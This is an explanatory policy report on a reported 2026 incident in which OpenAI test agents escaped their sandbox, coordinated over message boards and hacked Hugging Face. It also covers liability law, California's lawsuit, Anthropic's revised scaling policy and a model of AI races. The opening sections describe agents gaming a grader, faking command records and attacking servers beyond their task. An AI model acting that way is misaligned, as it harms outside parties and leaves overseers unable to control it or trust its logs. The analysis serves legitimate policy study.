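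Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a general method for producing the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check their records and fail them for cheating, so they set out to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and got full marks.

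After agents had left their test environment and reached the internet, some suggested that Hugging Face might hold useful information. On 11 July, agents got into the company's systems. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, running commands on 41 servers and copying four private collections of code.

The evidence about motive comes from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check this sorting closely, and written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives a model. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

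### How the two companies found out

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, most of them recorded in its own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI finds a security breach, makes repairs and resumes testing |
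| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they are |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced because its attacker had stolen them.

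### Seven hundred copies

A human gang of 700 would struggle to keep a secret. If each member independently had a 1% chance of warning somebody, the chance that nobody would do so is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If the 700 were copies of one model that all made the same decision, with the same 1% chance of giving a warning, the chance of no warning would be 99%.

Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The shared model doesn't fully explain why so many joined, since the agents also had similar tasks and recruited each other. Copies of a model can also decide differently, and at least one agent called the plan malicious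 and stayed out.

The speed of the attack was less unusual. The agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after running their first command on one server. That is fast, but skilled human hackers can also move within hours. Hugging Face shut the agents out after about two and a half days. By comparison, the median time to discover an intruder was 11 days in the cases the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024. OpenAI took another week to learn what its agents had done, whereas an ordinary hacker knows that he is attacking somebody.

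Nobody had planned the attack, so investigators had to work out how unsolvable tasks, training that rewarded persistence and cooperation, and a false belief about a grader had combined to cause it. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computing to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and the team could not rule out that it misled them.

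About 7% of the records were also false, because agents had made it look as though they ran one command when they had run another. All the fakes that the investigators found were small tests aimed at the imagined grader, not at people. But OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding. A court that relied on such records would need to know which account was right.

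### Computer-crime law and the missing culprit

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission, even if they don't intend to cause damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to get into the computers without permission, even though he had not meant to crash them.

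OpenAI's engineers told their agents to attack test programs, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at the company wanted them to break into Hugging Face. A prosecutor might call it reckless to let the test run after the alert of 27 June, but recklessness about what a program might do is not intent for it to enter someone else's computer, and nobody can prosecute the program. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said that a foreign state that did the same would probably have broken this law. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement, which was then looking for an unknown intruder.

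### Did OpenAI have to report it?

KQED concluded that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law requires a loss of control to be reported only if someone dies or is hurt, and KQED reads it as excluding the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to argument, because SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. That would be difficult if the agents meant to trick only a grader.

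In Europe, the five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches might have applied because GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market. It is less clear that the AI Act covers the research model that carried out most of the break-in, since OpenAI had never offered it to anyone.

A stricter deadline would hardly have changed when the public learned of the attack. OpenAI announced it a day after making the connection, sooner than either law requires. Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't help when a company is slow to discover one. A duty to report near misses would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to explain the events of 26 May or 27 June to an outside official, someone might have asked why the tests were still running.

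Other companies may have had similar escapes. KQED could find only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had disclosed any. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log every incident and investigate the worst.

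### Suing for carelessness

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, which does not depend on intent. It would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused Hugging Face's losses. Tran's concern that courts can't trace harm from AI to a defendant hardly applies, since OpenAI has published a detailed account of its part. The warnings in the table above would make OpenAI's conduct harder to defend. But a payment for some weeks of repairs would be small for a company of OpenAI's size and would barely change its behaviour.

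A court could also impose liability regardless of the precautions taken, as the law does for some especially dangerous activities. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, generally pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. No American court has yet decided whether testing a model's ability to hack, with its safety filters off, is one of those activities.

### An investigation on the company's terms

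METR and Redwood had unusually good access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read the agents' reasoning and questioned nine researchers. OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues called the investigation an excellent precedent.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The dates it chose excluded the May message boards and the later break-in to its own systems. The investigation also didn't cover the training that had produced the behaviour, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

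A comment on the *Brief independent investigation* post called for investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, required by law if companies refuse. The NTSB decides for itself what to examine and publishes what it finds. In return, American law bars anyone suing for damages from using its reports as evidence, so airlines and pilots have less reason to hide their mistakes. A similar arrangement might suit AI companies. OpenAI invited outsiders in when it already faced public anger and possible lawsuits, and another company could reasonably decide to keep its records private.

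### California's lawsuit

State officials soon demanded more information than OpenAI had volunteered. Fifteen states jointly asked the company for answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

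Bonta relies on two old laws that don't mention AI. One forbids unfair or misleading business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while breaking its own internal policies. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have some freedom in deciding what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of a million misled customers as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

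The other law covers public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger a whole community, such as a polluted river. It lets a court order the offender to remove the danger. Californian local governments used it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was poisonous, and in 2019 three of the companies settled for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment over opioid painkillers because it thought the state had applied nuisance law too broadly.

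Bonta bases his case on foreseeability rather than intent. He argues that OpenAI knew its models could hack and behave unpredictably, removed their safeguards, put them in a flawed test environment and missed or ignored signs that they had got out. In his view, this made an attack on somebody predictable, even if nobody chose the victim. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said at a press conference.

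OpenAI's published account suggests how the company might defend itself. It describes the attack as unintended and the result of a rare combination of events, including previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. When California sued, OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

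The state seems to have the better argument on foreseeability. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and seven weeks earlier OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The nuisance claim looks harder, because one attack on one company is not obviously a danger to the community. Bonta therefore stresses that the danger continues. He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all of them.

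The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's report, an internal alert came first and the conversation with Hugging Face confirmed the link. In early December the case was at its earliest stage, and the allegations were unproven. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.

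### Nuclear power as a model for larger losses

Ordinary lawsuits can handle losses on the scale of Hugging Face's, but not $100 billion of damage by agents, because the developer could not pay. American lawmakers faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers would cover only $60 million per plant and companies refused to build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress amended and extended to 2065, now provides for payment in three steps.

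First, each operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, the two layers together come to

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

The industry owes nothing above that sum, but Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims. After a serious release of radiation, victims would not have to prove that the operator was careless. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, so operators have never had to pay into the second layer.

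Cristian Trout, who also proposed government cover for AI developers' largest losses, argued in 2024 for a similar regime. Developers of frontier models would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and would have to carry insurance. In a version with a shared pool, five developers might each buy $1 billion of insurance and promise to pay up to $10 billion after a disaster caused by any of them. Up to $51 billion would then be available, made up of the responsible developer's insurance and the five contributions.

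Sharing the bill would give rival AI developers a reason to inspect each other. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up a joint institute that sends teams to review each plant and presses the weaker ones to improve. An AI developer that might owe $10 billion for a competitor's mistake would want to check the competitor's test environment, and might hesitate to rush for an advantage.

The main objection is to the cap, which works as a subsidy because others bear any loss above it. Compensation after the Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, roughly four times the whole American pool. The cap also weakens deterrence, since an operator whose reactor melts down pays the pool no more per reactor than the other operators do. Nuclear operators have two other reasons to be careful. A meltdown destroys the operator's own plant, and a federal regulator can refuse or withdraw a licence.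 An AI developer would still have its model after a disaster, and no American agency licenses frontier models. With few members, the pool would also be small compared with the worst losses, and foreign developers might stay out of it.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI needs exceptional measures of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They distinguish what a model can do from the power people give it, and argue that developers and users can limit that power with established engineering methods such as restricted access, monitoring, audits and automatic shut-offs. They also expect that dangerous systems will usually fail in less important settings before anyone trusts them in more important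 ones. They therefore argue that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, and be wary of policies that concentrate AI in a few hands to prevent speculative disasters.

Much of what happened in July fits their view. Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down on its own, as KQED reported, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, which is a standard response to a break-in. OpenAI's remedies, including tighter isolation and faster alerts, are also familiar security measures. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that, in the same tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and controls that customers get. The company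 produced these figures itself, after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that the failure was avoidable.

Other facts count against them. OpenAI never released the research model, so this was not a case of a model failing in an unimportant setting before its release. The test itself harmed an outsider, so testing cannot simply serve as a safe stage for dangerous systems to fail. OpenAI had also found a breach, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but within about a day agents had reached the internet again by a different route. Familiar safeguards are weaker when thousands of copies of the system they contain look for gaps day and night. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, took a much darker view than Narayanan and Kapoor. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

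The stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view concerns OpenAI's conduct more than the technology. Familiar safeguards would probably have worked, but OpenAI, one of the richest AI developers, had not applied them to its most persistent model, and its staff let a test continue after tracing an alert to that test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that firms in every industry have neglected safety until lawsuits, insurers and regulators made neglect expensive, though with steamboat boilers that process took decades.

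Details of the 80 or more other losses of control could help settle the question. If routine alarms caught nearly all of them within minutes, the attack on Hugging Face looks like a rare failure of OpenAI's safeguards. If many ended only because an agent ran out of time or found nothing worth attacking, OpenAI had been relying on luck.

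## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

When a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a running ExploitGym test in June 2026, they had to decide on the spot whether to stop it. Anthropic had tried to make such decisions in advance. In September 2023 it listed dangerous abilities that would require stronger safeguards, and promised to pause if those safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, arguing that the world could be less safe if a careful company stopped alone.

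### The policy of 2023

Anthropic called the document its Responsible Scaling Policy, after the industry's word for building ever larger models. The policy was a conditional commitment based on a series of AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models on sale in 2023 needed level 2 precautions. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon would need level 3 precautions, including filters that are hard to get around and better protection against theft. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and planned to fill them in as models approached them.

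Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. Because a launch could then depend on the safety team's work, the rest of the company had a reason to help. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons. The company put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on these policies.

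Anthropic's promise named the danger signs and the response, which made it much more specific than the one DuPont made about CFCs in the 1970s. But Anthropic, like DuPont, would decide for itself what the evidence showed.

### How binding the promise was

The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Version 2, published in October 2024, had a wider exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy at any time.

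Many people nevertheless understood the policy as a firm promise to stop, and Zvi Mowshowitz collects some of their statements in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later.

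After the change, Hubinger replied that he had only said where the lines were, not that they would never move. His words support that reading, but a promise that a company can rewrite at will is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust the company or work for it. Williams and Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

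### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its level 3 ones. Most of the stronger measures that earlier versions presented as Anthropic's own obligations are now recommendations to the industry, including security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

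Version 3.0 also drops a requirement for any model able to do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the danger of such a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The new version also removes radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers and does not include cyberattacks, which earlier versions had marked only for further study.

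Anthropic replaced the duty to pause with a promise of more openness. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and reported reaching the goal in October 2026 (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

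Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models outweigh the dangers. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to dangers that rivals would create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has about 60 pages on whether the company's own models might work against it.

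Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see almost everything and can publish criticism without Anthropic's approval, but a bad review does not oblige the company to stop.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three situations in which Anthropic will respond to what its competitors are doing.

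| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay until it can |
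| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay in the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four serious competitors, and each has an 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe. If the chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four can do so. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and companies keep much of that evidence secret.

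### The threshold reached in November 2026

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. In version 3.1, released in April, it made explicit that it may pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, since it had always been free to do so. Later in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). In that version, the company writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

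Anthropic had the most trouble defining the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this meant doubling researchers' output, so Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, the yearly gain is ninefold. Two years of such progress in one would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

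The July revision added that the pace of research must rise. If research would have slowed by half without AI, and AI kept it at its old pace, the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants to detect AI progress that speeds up further AI progress. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost now also counts as the danger sign.

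In August, Anthropic reported that the pace had risen by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unpublished version of the report, disagreed about how clear this was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

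On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in documents for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what its current models could do. Using forecasts made the judgement early enough to be useful, because a speed-up appears in benchmark scores only after the research behind them is done. But Anthropic did not publish the forecasts, so outsiders cannot check them.

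Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to an ambitious programme of security research, and to recording all its critical development work and using AI to search the records for sabotage by people or models. It does not by itself require a delay. The first promise in the appendix would require one if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, but Anthropic has not said that it has such evidence. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about the company if it ever made a long and costly pause. In early December it was still unclear whether this pause would be long and costly.

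### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

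Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but see a loss in giving up the promise. A company that paused at great expense would have shown it took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments or rivals to act. Publishing a report that calls the risk too high and then releasing the model anyway would not have that effect. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that the world is safer if Anthropic keeps competing than if it pauses, which is hard to test and which the company has an obvious interest in believing.

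Anthropic had also hoped that governments would take over the harder tasks by the time its models were dangerous enough to need them. The US government instead prioritized growth and competition with other countries. RAND, an American research institute, has judged that protection against the most capable state hackers is currently impossible without help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. Anthropic's efforts in February fell short of what its own reasoning called for, though it has since drafted the federal bill on blocking dangerous models.

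The thresholds were also hard to measure. Anthropic's models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models came out before the studies ended. The evidence on AI research was even weaker. In February, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not replace its junior researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because the model had already reached the top of most of the tests.

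A developer can treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it introduced the level 3 safeguards without being sure that it needed them, and it found the burden reasonable. A rule that every unclear result be treated as a sign of danger could have preserved the old policy. At the higher levels, though, that rule might have required Anthropic to stop for years because of a test that nobody trusted.

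The old rule also gave Anthropic staff a motive to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger expensive security work or a pause. Under the new rule, staff can report a high risk without forcing the company to pause. Their reports are therefore more believable, but they have less effect on what the company does.

Critics were divided over what should have happened instead. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had admitted the change before it had to do so because of a dangerous model, but regarded what remained of the policy as statements of intent. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded that the company had misjudged how the politics would develop, but thought the new promises of openness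 had some weight. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as the most honest option available. They still wanted firm promises that would be easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their safeguards to their rivals' conduct. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer.

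Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is vaguer. It presents the company's stricter measures partly as recommendations to the industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. It also warns that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them, and it doesn't list steps the company would have to take before doing less.

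OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may weaken them if a rival is careless, while Anthropic now starts with weaker ones and will add to them if all its rivals are careful. The two policies may have the same effect in practice, because one careless developer is enough to release OpenAI from some of its requirements and to keep the second promise in Anthropic's appendix from taking effect. But OpenAI's policy has the advantage of requiring the company to say openly when it lowers its standards.

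### A model of a race

The two-player payoff tables near the start show why a developer might race, but not how far it would cut safety or how the number of rivals matters. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied both questions in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013.

In their model, n teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

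A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams choose without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. They all settle on the same safety level, which cannot exceed 1:

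s = μ / (n × e)

With two teams, and μ and e both equal to 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5. If both had started at 0.6, each would have won half the time and got 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. A team that cut its safety to 0.59 would raise its chance of winning to about 0.51 and get slightly more than 0.30, so it gains by cutting. At 0.5, a team no longer gains by cutting to 0.49, because 0.51 × 0.49 is slightly less than the 0.25 it already gets. With four teams, each expects to win only a quarter of the time, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous, and the teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.25.

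If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can use its lead to be safer and still win. When it is ahead of the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ / e, again up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader can therefore be very safe when it is far ahead, but has almost no room for safety in a close race.

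With μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Four teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 61% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Four teams, e = 1 | 75% | 80% |

In this table, more teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the danger, but there are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is below one-seventh, going from two teams to three makes disaster slightly less likely, because the best of three teams is probably more capable and can take fewer risks. Disaster can also be more likely when teams know only their own capability than when they know everybody's. With two such teams and an enmity of 0.5, it happens 56% of the time.

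The first promise in Anthropic's appendix resembles what the leader does in this model. Anthropic would use a clear lead to make its models safer, and stop waiting once the lead was gone. A company acting purely in its own interest might do the same without a promise.

The model leaves out much of what makes restraint possible. Its teams choose once, cannot make agreements and face no regulator. It also assumes that only the winner's AI can do harm, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. Finally, it assumes that safety always costs speed, but a company may work faster if its agents do what they are told.

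Knowing how capable a rival is may tempt an AI company to cut corners, but this does not mean that companies should keep more secrets, because a conditional commitment works only if others can check the promised safeguards. Outside reviewers can, to some extent, separate information about safeguards from information about capabilities. METR saw Anthropic's unpublished figures and published its own judgement of the risk, while Anthropic removed details that might have helped other developers to move faster.

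### Limiting access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

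The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documents, describes the decision as a separate judgement about the danger of cyberattacks, a risk the new policy does not list. The decision is evidence against critics who expected Anthropic to release whatever it could sell once the promise was gone. It also shows how little outsiders could learn from the written policy about what the company would do.

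Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it gave up. The model's list price was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, so many ordinary customers might not have bought it. Anthropic also kept selling its other models, and the announcement brought the company a lot of publicity.

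Anthropic set no end date and did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to sell models of similar strength once it had better safeguards. On 9 November, seven months after the announcement, it published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zinner describes as the company's newest released model.

Anthropic's lead over competitors was much shorter. A week after its announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on hacking, to security professionals it had vetted. On 23 April it released GPT-5.5 to paying customers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a week later that GPT-5.5 solved about 70% of its hardest hacking tasks, roughly as many as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network.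 OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with filters against hacking, so customers could not freely use all of this ability.

Sixteen days is very little time to repair software, and more than 99% of the flaws found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. Access limits can also fail. Bloomberg reported later in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through a contractor's system. Still, the organisations with access got a head start that they would not have had if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at once. OpenAI's vetting of security professionals suggests that rivals can adopt the same approach.

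### Removing an ability before release

A company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot limit access afterwards, so it has to make the model itself less dangerous. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

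Moonshot gave up a measurable amount of ability by deleting texts about attacking software, which is more than most companies have done. But the deletion undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model, because a system that is good at writing and repairing software has most of the skills needed to attack it. Moonshot released the model for download on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing knowledge back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

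### No plan for acting together

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) criticises company policies for concentrating on prevention. Developers test models, set thresholds and restrict use, but have built little capacity to respond together when prevention fails. The paper attributes this to incentives. A company that pays for shared emergency arrangements bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors.

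The paper's remedies come from nuclear safety, pandemic planning and the protection of power grids and similar systems. Companies and governments would agree in advance who does what in an emergency, follow common procedures and maintain a permanent coordinating body.

OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and such arrangements could have shortened that time. Under an agreed procedure, Hugging Face could have sent the traces the attackers left to every large developer as soon as it had shut the attackers out, and each developer would have had to search its own records.

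The largest American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. Companies could use this agreement to warn each other, but it would not settle which of them should stop training or withdraw a model if they all discovered the same dangerous fault, or how long the others would wait if one refused.

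## The attempts to slow AI development jointly in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to slow down together. Seven months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because rivals might carry on without it. By the end of November OpenAI was also calling for common limits, and both companies had held back some of their work. They had not agreed on when to stop, and no law required them to.

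| Date in 2026 | Step | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| September | Amodei proposes outside evaluators, limits shared by companies in democracies, and talks with China | Anthropic has let evaluators in; the rest is a proposal |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Done |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Signed, but voluntary |
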